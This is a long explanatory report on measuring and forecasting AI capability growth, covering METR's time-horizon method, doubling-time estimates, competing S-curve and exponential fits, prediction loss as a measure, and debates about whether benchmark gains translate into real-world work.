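Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one ability determines performance on everything, and developers can only raise or lower it. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers work on them all at once. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because a company that concentrated on coding did not also get exceptional mathematical ability.

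AI could keep improving broadly in either world. But in the contingent world, developers would have to pay for each improvement separately, so fields where training data is scarce or nobody will pay would fall behind. A drop in investment would therefore slow progress more than in the other world.

Even conclusive evidence of a shared ability would not show that it can double. IQ tests measure a fairly robust common factor, but a person with an IQ of 150 is not 50 percent more intelligent than a person with an IQ of 100, because psychologists chose 100 as the average.

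Amodei's reply to the unevenness of AI is that models are advancing fairly uniformly. The correlations give him some support, since models tend to improve in many fields at once. But measuring uniformity again requires a common unit, because without one nobody can say whether a year's progress in biology equals a year's progress in coding. In Krakauer's data, scores rose by 9 percentage points a year on one test of general knowledge and 34 on a test of mathematics, but these rates don't show whether progress is uniform, because the tests differ in difficulty and both scores stop at 100.

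Amodei's argument allows for uneven progress. It requires AI to surpass the best people in most fields within a few years, even if it does so in mathematics long before biology. But a common factor alone isn't enough to predict when AI will surpass them in the slower fields.

### Measures with a real unit

Some measures of AI have a natural unit, such as the odds that one model beats another in a contest, and doubling those odds has a clear meaning. But a model that beats a rival in 999 out of 1,000 coding contests may be slightly better at coding and extremely consistent, not necessarily 999 times better.

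Prediction error, or loss, is another candidate measure of capability. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that companies use perplexity to compare their models and agree on safety limits. Perplexity is the loss converted into a number of equally likely choices. Loss and perplexity contain the same information, but the same improvement gives a different ratio in each. In the formula by Kaplan and colleagues, a thousandfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 29 percent and perplexity by more than half.

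Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with his own company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He considers loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training. But loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a company could make a model far more useful without changing it. Loss may also fall faster without a matching speedup in capability. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that OpenAI's loss on a fixed sample of its own code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the preceding years. Few people would conclude that OpenAI's models are gaining intelligence seven times faster.

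The time horizon is the strongest candidate for a quantity that can double, because hours have a true zero and everyone understands them. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) explains that METR ties an abstract ability score to something outside the model, the time a task takes people. The ECI isn't tied to an outside measure in this way, so it can combine many more benchmarks but is harder to interpret.

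This answers part of the objection. "The length of task that models can complete doubles every four months" is a meaningful claim that could turn out to be false. Some measurement errors also wouldn't change the doubling time. For example, if METR had timed people who worked half as fast, every task would have seemed twice as long and every time horizon would have doubled.

Lewis replies that hours are a real unit of time but not of ability. METR's engineers completed some tasks from the organisation's code about ten times faster than the people it had recruited for comparison, and nobody would infer that the engineers were ten times as intelligent. The time people need also seems to grow exponentially as a task gets harder for them. If so, a model that improves by equal steps will show exponential growth in hours, and that growth would come from how people work as much as from how AI improves.

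He also thinks that treating hours as capability leads to absurd results. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719, so a single upgrade added 426 minutes, more than all previous AI research put together. This objection is weakened by the fact that something similar happens whenever a quantity doubles. Each doubling of the transistor count also added as many transistors as all the earlier doublings had produced, and engineers don't find that absurd. The example does show that most people don't think of intelligence this way.

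Hours are therefore a reasonable unit for one part of Amodei's definition, the requirement that AI work alone for hours, days or weeks. They are much less useful for judging whether it is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner, which the definition also requires. Lewis asks how long an average physicist would have needed to discover general relativity in 1915. There may be no answer, because some problems need a better idea rather than more time, and a trend measured in hours can't show when AI will have that idea.

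## How METR measures the length of task AI can do

The trend that people most often compare to Moore's law is the growth of METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In November 2026, METR estimated that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. Doubling took two years under Moore's law, so the time horizon has recently been growing nearly seven times as fast.

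### From a set of tasks to one number

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They started with 170 tasks that a computer can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Of these, 66 were single steps that take a person one to 30 seconds, 97 took between a minute and 30 hours, and seven were research problems with a fixed length of eight hours.

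| Time a person takes | Example |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a program that converts data to a new format, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster |

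The researchers then timed professionals, who had about five years' experience on average, on more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. Twenty-one tasks had no successful timed attempt, so the researchers estimated their lengths.

Next, each model attempted each task about eight times, using software that let it run commands and see the results. METR counted each attempt as a success or a failure. If a task gave a score, an attempt succeeded when it reached a level that represented human performance.

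For each model, a computer then fitted a curve to the results:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the length of the task and *h* is the model's time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. The slope, β, determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. This is a logistic curve, like the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, but difficulty is the logarithm of the time a person needs. METR chooses the *h* and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones, so that 20 variations on one problem don't dominate the result.

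On the original tasks, for example, METR put GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes, according to a forum comment by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. Those two points imply a β of about 0.81, and the formula gives the rest of the curve.

| Length of task | GPT-5's chance of success on the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
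| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 24 hours | 13% |

A 50 percent success rate on two-hour tasks is an average, and the chance of success can differ from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

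The last step is to plot each model's horizon on a logarithmic scale against its release date and fit a straight line. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes, 3,300 times as long. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled every 207 days, or roughly seven months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

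They trusted this slope more than any one model's horizon, because unusually easy or hard tasks shift every model's horizon together. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, an independent reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), changed the estimated doubling time by less than 10 percent.

### What the number does not mean

The hours in a 27-hour horizon measure how long a person would need, not how long the model works. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and look things up less. In a January note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) described the horizon as the amount of unbroken human labour that a model can replace 50% of the time.

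The parts of a long task must also depend on each other. A model that solves a thousand one-hour problems has still only done one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each have solved one. METR means something more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

Reading the horizon as a share of jobs would be an even bigger mistake. The people METR timed were new to each task, like new hires. On a small set of fixes to METR's own software, where its engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than contractors, Kwa and colleagues found that the models did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the engineers' times would predict. If the same ratio held for longer tasks, a task that took a contractor 27 hours would take someone who knew the software between 1.5 and 5.5 hours.

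Horizons also vary between kinds of work. METR found similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter in tasks that involved looking at a computer screen and operating the computer. It estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

Even in software, doubling the time horizon does not halve the work left for people. In its January note, METR points out that a model that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways that take longer to fix. People also have to write the instructions and check the result. For work that is hard to check, or where mistakes have serious consequences, a 98 percent success rate may still be too low.

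### The record up to early 2026

In January 2026, METR expanded its task collection from 170 tasks to 228 and re-tested 14 models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gives a doubling time of 131 days, or 4.3 months, for models released since 2023. For the whole period since 2019, the doubling time was 196 days, the same as on the old tasks, though METR had not re-tested the oldest models.

Part of the faster rate came from the new tasks. The doubling time since 2023 had been 165 days on the old ones. The new collection lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55 percent, which made the trend line steeper even though the models hadn't changed. METR thought the new tasks were better overall but probably differed slightly in difficulty. The doubling time therefore depends on the set of tasks as well as the models, and a difference of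 a month or so between two estimates may not mean much.

METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, was very uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, did not take it literally and gives the 95 percent confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. The model would be barely better than Claude Opus 4.5 at the bottom of that range, while at the top it would succeed half the time at tasks that take a person more than a week of full-time work.

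The interval was so wide because the test had few tasks hard enough for Opus 4.6. No task was longer than 30 hours and few came close, so there was little data on where the model began to fail. The estimate therefore depended heavily on the shape of the curve, which the easy tasks strongly affected. In a March note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. This improved the model's record, yet its horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Occasional failures on easy tasks had made the curve slope more gently, so it stayed above 50 percent for longer tasks.

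Leaving out the tasks that METR had published had a larger effect, reducing the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR thought this was more likely because those tasks included several optimization problems, which Opus 4.6 is especially good at, than because the model had seen the tasks in training. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. METR had also just corrected an error in its curve fitting, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent.

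Most of the alternative methods that METR tried gave a shorter 50% horizon, so 12 hours was probably somewhat too high. Their estimates were generally within the published interval, though, and even seven hours would have been longer than METR's figure for any model a few months earlier.

### Running out of long tasks

METR could have narrowed the interval with more tasks that take days or weeks, but these are difficult to make. Each one must be a single piece of work that can't be split up, make sense to an outsider, and have an automatic scoring method that a model can't trick. Most real projects of that length involve colleagues, changing instructions and results that somebody has to judge, so a task designed without these may resemble few people's actual work.

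Timing people on such tasks is extremely expensive. In the original study, people succeeded in about half of their attempts at tasks longer than a minute. Suppose METR wanted ten tasks of one working month, or 167 hours, and three successful timings of each. The successful attempts would take about 5,000 hours and, if half of all attempts failed near the end, the failed ones would take another 5,000. The total is about four times the hours people spent on the whole original study.

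METR has mostly had to estimate how long its longest tasks take people. As of January 2026, it had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. By its own analysis, about 80 percent of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. An error of a factor of four is two doublings, which can misplace a task by more than half a year of AI progress.

Tasks rank among the longest partly because they are long and partly because somebody overestimated them, so these errors exaggerate the horizons of the best models instead of simply cancelling out. METR's rough correction would shorten those horizons by about 30 percent, but the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 60 percent. If the estimates for long tasks are too high as a group, the recent trend is also too steep, because only recent models can do those tasks.

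By May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Cotra had already predicted that her colleagues might struggle to create software tasks long enough to keep measuring AI through the end of the year.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) extended the measurements to new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, they reported in November that public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on these tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The new collection includes tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). It also includes more open-ended work, at which models remain weaker.

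Some press coverage gave a higher figure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week, normally around 40 hours. At the current rate of progress, going from 27 to 40 hours takes only about two months.

The best horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. At the original rate of one doubling every seven months, it would have reached about seven hours twenty months later, but it was measured at 27. That is 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months, which is close to METR's figure of 3.6 months given that the two measurements used different tasks. This growth is strong evidence that horizons have been growing faster than they did on average from 2019 to 2025, since the old trend could hold only if the new tasks exaggerated the horizon almost fourfold.

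### Extending the trend from 27 hours

A work-month of 167 hours is 6.2 times as long as 27 hours, so reaching it takes 2.6 doublings (the base-2 logarithm of 6.2). A work-year of about 2,000 hours is 74 times as long as 27 hours, which takes 6.2 doublings.

| Target | Doublings from 27 hours | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work-month, half the time | 2.6 | 9 to 10 months | 18 months |
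| Work-year, half the time | 6.2 | 22 months | 43 months |

Counting from November 2026, AI would do half of month-long tasks by about September 2027 at the recent rate, or by mid-2028 at the old one. It would do half of year-long tasks in autumn 2028 or mid-2030, respectively. Kwa and colleagues' central estimate in 2025 for month-long tasks was mid-2029, though they noted that it could be 2027 if the faster progress of 2024 and early 2025 continued.

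If the true horizon is 13.5 hours instead of 27, every date in the table is only one doubling later, but the choice between the two rates moves the date for a work-year by almost two years. The calculation also assumes that the rate stays constant, although feedback from AI research and limits on compute could both change it.

A less obvious assumption is that each doubling is about as hard as the last. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* found that going from three minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nobody knows how hard the step from a day's work to a month's will be. It could be easy if long projects mostly consist of short ones, because a model that can plan and correct its mistakes for 27 hours may need little else to continue for 167. But the step could be hard if long projects require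 skills that short tasks never test, such as noticing in the third week that the original plan was wrong.

It is also unclear what a year-long horizon would mean. In its January note, METR asks whether a model with a three-year horizon could replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager, or one who gets none. METR could not say, because it had no tasks in which a model and a person exchanged messages. The work-month figure is a reasonable forecast about well-specified software projects, but the work-year figure is closer to arithmetic than to a prediction about anything METR could now measure.

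### Why reliable work comes later

Ord proposed a simple way to estimate how much shorter a task must be for a model to do it reliably, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He supposed that a model is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, with minutes again measured in human working time. The chance of getting through a task of length *t* is then

*p* = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

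The 50% horizon, *h*, works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. A model with a one-hour horizon has a 50% chance of finishing a one-hour task, a 25% chance for a two-hour task and a 12.5% chance for a three-hour task. Solving the formula for task length, *t*, gives the horizon at any other success rate.

| Success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | If the 50% horizon is 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
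| 50% | 1 | 27 hours |
| 80% | about 1/3 | 8.7 hours |
| 99% | about 1/70 | 23 minutes |

Ord's model also predicts how long AI will take to become more reliable at tasks of a given length. The 80% horizon reaches that length 1.6 doublings after the 50% horizon does, and the 99% horizon reaches it 6.1 doublings after. At seven months per doubling, these delays are about 11 months and three and a half years. At 3.6 months, they are about six months and 22 months. If AI can do half of month-long tasks in September 2027, the model predicts that at the faster rate it will do 99% of them in mid-2029, if the trend lasts that long.

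METR measured shorter 80% horizons than Ord's model predicts. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while Ord's model predicts about three times. For GPT-5, the model predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, but METR measured 25. The 80% horizon was still growing just as fast as the 50% horizon, doubling every 204 days.

A constant failure rate could produce this gap if tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose a model has a half-life of 16 hours on half of all tasks and one hour on the other half. Overall, it succeeds on about 50 percent of three-hour tasks and about 80 percent of 40-minute tasks. The ratio of those two lengths is 4.5, well within METR's range, even though the failure rate is constant within each task. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on some two-hour tasks and always failed on others, which suggests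 that such differences in difficulty are large.

Ord later wrote that models probably don't have a constant failure rate after all, and that it declines "as the task goes on", as quoted in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026). But the paper argues that one can't infer this from success rates on tasks of different lengths, because a mix of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern. If the failure rate does fall during a task, a model that has survived the first few hours of a project will probably finish it. But if the tasks merely differ in difficulty, surviving those hours mostly shows that the project was one of the easier ones, and rerunning the model on a hard one will seldom help.

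The size of the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is uncertain. METR's fitted curve for Opus 4.6 gave an 80% horizon of a little over an hour, roughly a tenth of its 50% horizon. When METR removed the model's failures on very short tasks, the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon fell to about four, so a few odd mistakes on easy problems accounted for much of the gap. For a 50% horizon of 27 hours, ratios between four and ten give an 80% horizon of about three to seven hours.

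Nobody has measured a 99% horizon. METR estimates that measuring one would require about 300 very different tasks in each range of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model would score only 98%, so its 99% horizon would come out as zero.

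## Which curve fits the record

An exponential, an S-curve and a faster-than-exponential curve can all closely fit the time horizons METR has measured, and they differ mainly in their forecasts. The record rules out an S-curve with a low ceiling. It is also strong evidence against a single growth rate since 2019, because horizons doubled about every seven months at first and about every four months recently. It does not yet show which of the remaining curves AI is following.

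### An S-curve with a date

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued in February that METR's data supported a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They took 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, and fitted an S-curve to their time horizons:

*h* = γ / (1 + e^(−(δ₁*d* + δ₂)))

Here *h* is the time horizon, *d* is the model's release date and γ is the ceiling. The other two numbers set how steep the curve is and when it rises. The curve rises fastest at its turning point, where it has reached half its ceiling. METR had also fitted an S-curve and reported a turning point far in the future. Ge and colleagues estimated that it fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper came out.

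Ge and colleagues' S-curve had about a twelfth of the average squared error of METR's exponential, but they acknowledge that the comparison is unfair to the exponential. They fitted the S-curve to the horizons themselves, whereas METR fits the logarithms. When errors are measured in minutes, the newest models affect the fit most because their horizons are longest. An error of half on GPT-4's four-minute horizon is two minutes, while an error of a tenth on GPT-5's is 14. The S-curve could therefore achieve a low average error by fitting the last few models closely, largely regardless of how well it fitted the earlier ones. It also has one more adjustable parameter than the exponential.

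Later models provide a better test. The best models of mid-2025 had horizons of about two hours, so a curve that was then halfway to its ceiling would level off at about four hours. Using its 2026 tasks, METR raised its estimate of GPT-5's horizon by 55 percent, to about 3.5 hours. Raising the ceiling by the same proportion puts it at about six hours. The table compares this adjusted curve with two exponentials that start from GPT-5 in August 2025.

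| | February 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S-curve that turned in June 2025 | under 6 hours | about 6 hours |
| Doubling every 7 months | 6 hours | 15 hours |
| Doubling every 4.3 months | 9 hours | 39 hours |
| METR's measurement | 12 hours | 27 hours |

The February measurement, for Claude Opus 4.6, was too uncertain to settle much, since its confidence interval went down to 5.3 hours. The November measurement is more than four times the curve's ceiling. It comes from a harder set of tasks, but those tasks would have to exaggerate the horizon more than fourfold for the curve to fit. The curve would still not fit if METR had overestimated all human times by the same proportion, because the ceiling would shrink along with the measurements.

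Ge and colleagues also proposed a model that splits a model's horizon into two parts:

*h* = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

"Base" is the ability a model gains from pre-training and ordinary fine-tuning. "Reasoning" is the ability it gains from training to think step by step, and it is zero for models without that training. Each part follows its own S-curve. In the fit, base ability reaches its turning point in November 2024 and reasoning in June 2026. The resulting forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026 and then flattens.

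This version has held up better. METR's seven-month trend gives a horizon of about six hours in June 2026 on the old tasks. If base ability had almost stopped growing by then, the ceiling would be at most about 12 hours, or 19 on the 2026 tasks. The measured 27 hours is 1.4 times that 19-hour ceiling, which is well within the possible error.

They support the idea with a theorem about several S-curves multiplied together, each starting to flatten later than the one before. The product grows exponentially at first, slows whenever one curve flattens, and levels off after the last one does. With two equal curves, the doubling time doubles once the first has flattened. AI's doubling time has shortened instead, so this simplified version does not match the record. The fitted model can produce a speed-up because it adds reasoning as a new ingredient in 2024.

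Their stated aim was to "highlight the fragility of existing forecasts", not to make a rigorous forecast of their own, and they considered continued exponential growth plausible. In a way, the failure of their first curve supports their point, because fitting a standard formula to fifteen data points gave a turning point that was precise to the day but wrong. The seven-month exponential was also too low, but by less.

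The failed prediction is evidence only against an S-curve with that particular ceiling. On an S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 hours, growth at 27 hours is less than 3 percent slower than on a pure exponential, and no existing test could detect that difference. So AI could still be on an S-curve, and almost certainly is over a long enough time scale. But anyone predicting an S-curve can raise the ceiling after a prediction fails, so the claim that growth is about to level off is worth little unless it comes with a ceiling stated in advance.

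### Four shapes, one set of data

Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four models of how ability grows over time to METR's results for AI models up to GPT-5.2. Moss used the successes and failures on each task rather than horizons that had already been estimated. One model had ability growing in a straight line, two used curves that can accelerate, and one had ability approaching a ceiling. Ability corresponds to the logarithm of the horizon, so a straight line means the horizon grows exponentially. All four predicted the results about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

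| Shape | Horizon reaches one month | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | March 2028 to May 2029 |
| Faster than exponential (quadratic) | November 2027 | March 2027 to October 2028 |
| Power law, free to bend either way | January 2028 | May 2027 to January 2029 |
| S-curve | almost never | |

The dates fit a calendar month of about 730 hours, not a work-month of 167 hours. Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite on a particular date, but the estimated date hardly moved from the initial guess, so the data contained no information about it. The power law bent up when it could have bent down, which is a slight hint of acceleration.

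Thomas Kwa of METR replied that adding models going back to 2019 should narrow the choice. Moss added them, but the four shapes still scored about the same. The older models also put a visible kink in the record that no smooth curve followed well.

After a kink, the doubling time stays at its new, shorter value, whereas in faster-than-exponential growth it keeps shrinking. The recent estimates look more like a kink. For models released in 2024 and 2025, *METR Time Horizons* gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months, and Kinniment and colleagues found 3.6 in November 2026. If the doubling time had kept shrinking by 10 percent with each doubling, four more doublings would have brought it down to 2.3 months. The two estimates used different tasks, so a modest acceleration could have gone undetected, but probably not one that large.

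Other measures also suggest that progress sped up once, around the time reasoning models appeared in late 2024. Epoch AI found an acceleration in three of the four measures it examined. The exception was WeirdML V2, a test of machine-learning programming on which one straight line fitted best. It gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. If so, the acceleration reflects what developers trained their models to do rather than a general rise in the pace of AI.

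The blogger nostalgebraist looked at each company separately in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Growth in the industry's best score sped up only once, because OpenAI was in the lead after the first change and Anthropic caught up after the second. nostalgebraist therefore suspects that Anthropic got the same gain from reasoning training as OpenAI, a year later.

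This is a serious alternative to METR's view that AI's help with research explains most of Anthropic's acceleration. METR saw internal records that nostalgebraist did not, but it called its estimate of AI's share very uncertain. A late gain from reasoning should leave Anthropic on a new straight line, while help from steadily improving AI should keep making the line steeper.

### Why the slope is firmer than the levels

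METR treats the average time of the people who completed a task as the task's exact length, which ignores failed attempts and the small number of people who tried each task. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, published on 29 November 2026, accounted for both. Counting failed attempts raised the models' horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could really be 12 or 62 hours. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, so a doubling time of 3.6 months would stay between about 3.2 and 4.0 months.

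The slope is more reliable because it depends only on the ratios between horizons. Suppose models released eight months apart have horizons of one, four and 16 hours. If everyone METR timed was 2.3 times slower than a typical professional, the true horizons would be 0.43, 1.7 and 7 hours. Each is still four times the last, so the doubling time is still four months. On a logarithmic chart, the line moves down but keeps its slope. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, so correcting the error makes any forecast date about five months later.

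Horizons at 80 percent success are even less certain. Moss estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's at under a minute, while METR estimated 15 minutes, because Moss accounted for how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. A statistician who works with METR replied with a similar model that put recent systems' horizons at about twice METR's figures. Even the larger disagreement, about four doublings, moves a forecast by only a year and a half at the recent rate.

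An error changes the slope if it grows or shrinks with the length of the task. METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, a possibility ErnestScribbler could not test. Stronger people would finish sooner, so long tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and METR would understate the horizons of the newest models. As measured, the best horizon doubled 4.75 times between March 2025 and November 2026. If the people timed on the longest tasks were twice as fast as those timed on the short ones, the true rise was 5.75 doublings, and the doubling time was 3.5 months instead of 4.2. METR also tends to overestimate how long its longest tasks take, and an error of the same size in that direction would lengthen the doubling time to 5.3 months.

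The shape of the curve also depends on the assumption that each doubling of a task's length makes the task harder for AI by the same amount. The statisticians Drew Nguyen and William Fithian criticized this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a study from October 2026. Both versions of METR's method rely on it. The standard version gives each model its own slope, meaning how fast its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The other uses one slope for all models, which a March note by METR had found predicted results on unseen tasks better. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed this finding and used the shared slope as their baseline.

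The study used two models that let the relationship between a task's length and its difficulty for AI bend. The relationship was nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task was, on average, hardly harder for AI than a two-minute one. The first model makes only this change to the baseline. The second also gives each task its own difficulty and accounts for repeated attempts tending to end the same way. In METR's data, 83 percent of the sets of repeated attempts were all successes or all failures, while the baseline implied about 60 percent. Both models scored better than the baseline on all 12 of the study's prediction tests.

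The new horizons differ most from METR's for six models in the range of two to 15 minutes, and some of these horizons fall outside METR's original 95 percent intervals. The methods give nearly the same horizons for the strongest models. Nguyen and Fithian did not calculate new doubling times, and they say they are not challenging the exponential growth. Their results change the recent trend little, because it depends mostly on models well past the flat stretch.

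But the flat stretch shows that a chart of horizons can mislead. A slightly better model could jump from two-minute to half-hour tasks, which would look like a burst of progress. If difficulty rises unusually fast with length over some range of longer tasks, steady progress through that range would look like a stall. A future bend in the trend might therefore come from the tasks rather than from a change in the pace of AI progress.

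### When prediction error and capability disagree

OpenAI's figures for prediction error, or loss, show a much sharper break than any chart of horizons. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 OpenAI models. Up to February 2026 the loss fell by 0.022 a year, and after that by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. At those rates, it fell more in the nine months to November than in the previous four years.

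Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own capability index shows a break at that time, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). In a note of 5 December, three METR researchers suggested that this is because models also differ in how well they use extra output, such as long chains of reasoning. Improvement in this can raise benchmark scores while the loss barely changes. OpenAI's progress may have come from different mixtures of lower loss and better use of extra output over the years. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a format it reviews less thoroughly than its reports.

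The history fits this account fairly well. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and began to fall quickly with GPT-5.3. So OpenAI's models improved mostly through post-training from 2023 to 2025, and pre-training started contributing again in 2026. If reinforcement learning was contributing less by then, the two changes could have cancelled out and kept the index on a straight line.

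That would partly support Ge and colleagues, whose model has base ability flattening in late 2024 while reasoning drives further gains. But they assumed that an ingredient would stay flat once it had flattened, and OpenAI's base models then improved faster than before. A forecaster who fits an S-curve to each ingredient has to know that none will speed up again after it slows.

The break in the loss may not last. gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years and then released two years of research at once. If so, the loss was catching up and should soon fall more slowly. Toby Ord worries that the shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but acknowledges that the sample of text was small and that, during the period, OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens, which can affect the loss.

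Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published on 4 December, gives the catch-up story some support. According to Techkoll, METR thinks that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026 but that the change was less marked than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had already been falling while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The companies measured loss on different text, so the shapes of their curves are only roughly comparable. For now, the break is good evidence that pre-training at OpenAI has improved, but weak evidence that AI capability as a whole has departed from its straight-line trend.

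### How long it would take to tell

Suppose the best horizon was 27 hours in November 2026 and was doubling every 3.6 months. The next table extends that horizon along three curves that start at the same rate. In the last column, each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before.

| Months later | S-curve with a ceiling of 200 hours | Exponential | Faster than exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
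| 6 | 75 hours | 86 hours | 90 hours |
| 12 | 139 hours | 272 hours | 389 hours |
| 18 | 179 hours | 864 hours | 2,580 hours |
| 24 | 194 hours | 2,740 hours | 37,000 hours |

METR's confidence interval for a single model often runs from half the estimate to twice the estimate, so the three curves are indistinguishable after six months. After a year, the S-curve and the exponential differ just enough to give weak evidence for one over the other. After 18 months, in May 2028, they differ almost fivefold, and the exponential and the faster curve differ threefold. Averaging results from several models would reduce some of the error, but not the part that comes from using the same tasks. If the S-curve's ceiling were ten times higher, its bend would come about a year later.

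To see the difference this way, METR would need tasks that take people hundreds of hours. The alternative is to track success rates on tasks of a fixed length, which Nguyen and Fithian also plotted. If a model's success rate falls with task length as gradually as GPT-5's did, then after a year the exponential implies about 91 percent success on 16-hour tasks and the S-curve about 85 percent. Telling these two rates apart would take well over a hundred different tasks of about that length, and in January 2026 METR had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

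## Whether test results carry over to judgment and everyday work

AI's time horizon could keep doubling every few months without changing most people's work nearly as fast. A model that can finish a clearly described programming task that takes a person a week may still be bad at deciding which programs are worth a week's work, and a hospital or law firm may need years to find a use for it. Some serious critics of forecasts like Amodei's accept METR's curves and dispute only the conclusions drawn from them.

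### AI as a normal technology

The best-known version of this view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to matter about as much as electricity or the internet, and its largest effects to take decades. Researchers first have to invent better methods, which are most of what benchmarks measure. Companies then have to build products on those methods, and people and organizations have to change how they work.

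A method that works well can still be far from a good product. GPT-4 reportedly scored higher than about 90 percent of people on the American bar exam, but Narayanan and Kapoor think this is little evidence of whether it can practise law. An exam question supplies the facts and has an agreed answer, while a client may leave out a crucial fact. A product that is right nine times in ten can also be nearly useless if nobody can tell which answers are wrong.

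Adoption takes even longer. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came about forty years after the first power stations, once owners had rebuilt their factories around many small motors.

Amodei's forecast is about what AI can do rather than its effects, so it could be right even if adoption is slow. It would be wrong if AI still had poor judgment or were unreliable, because powerful AI has to work alone for weeks. The forecast therefore depends mainly on whether AI that does well on tests also does well at work.

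### Why training favours checkable tasks

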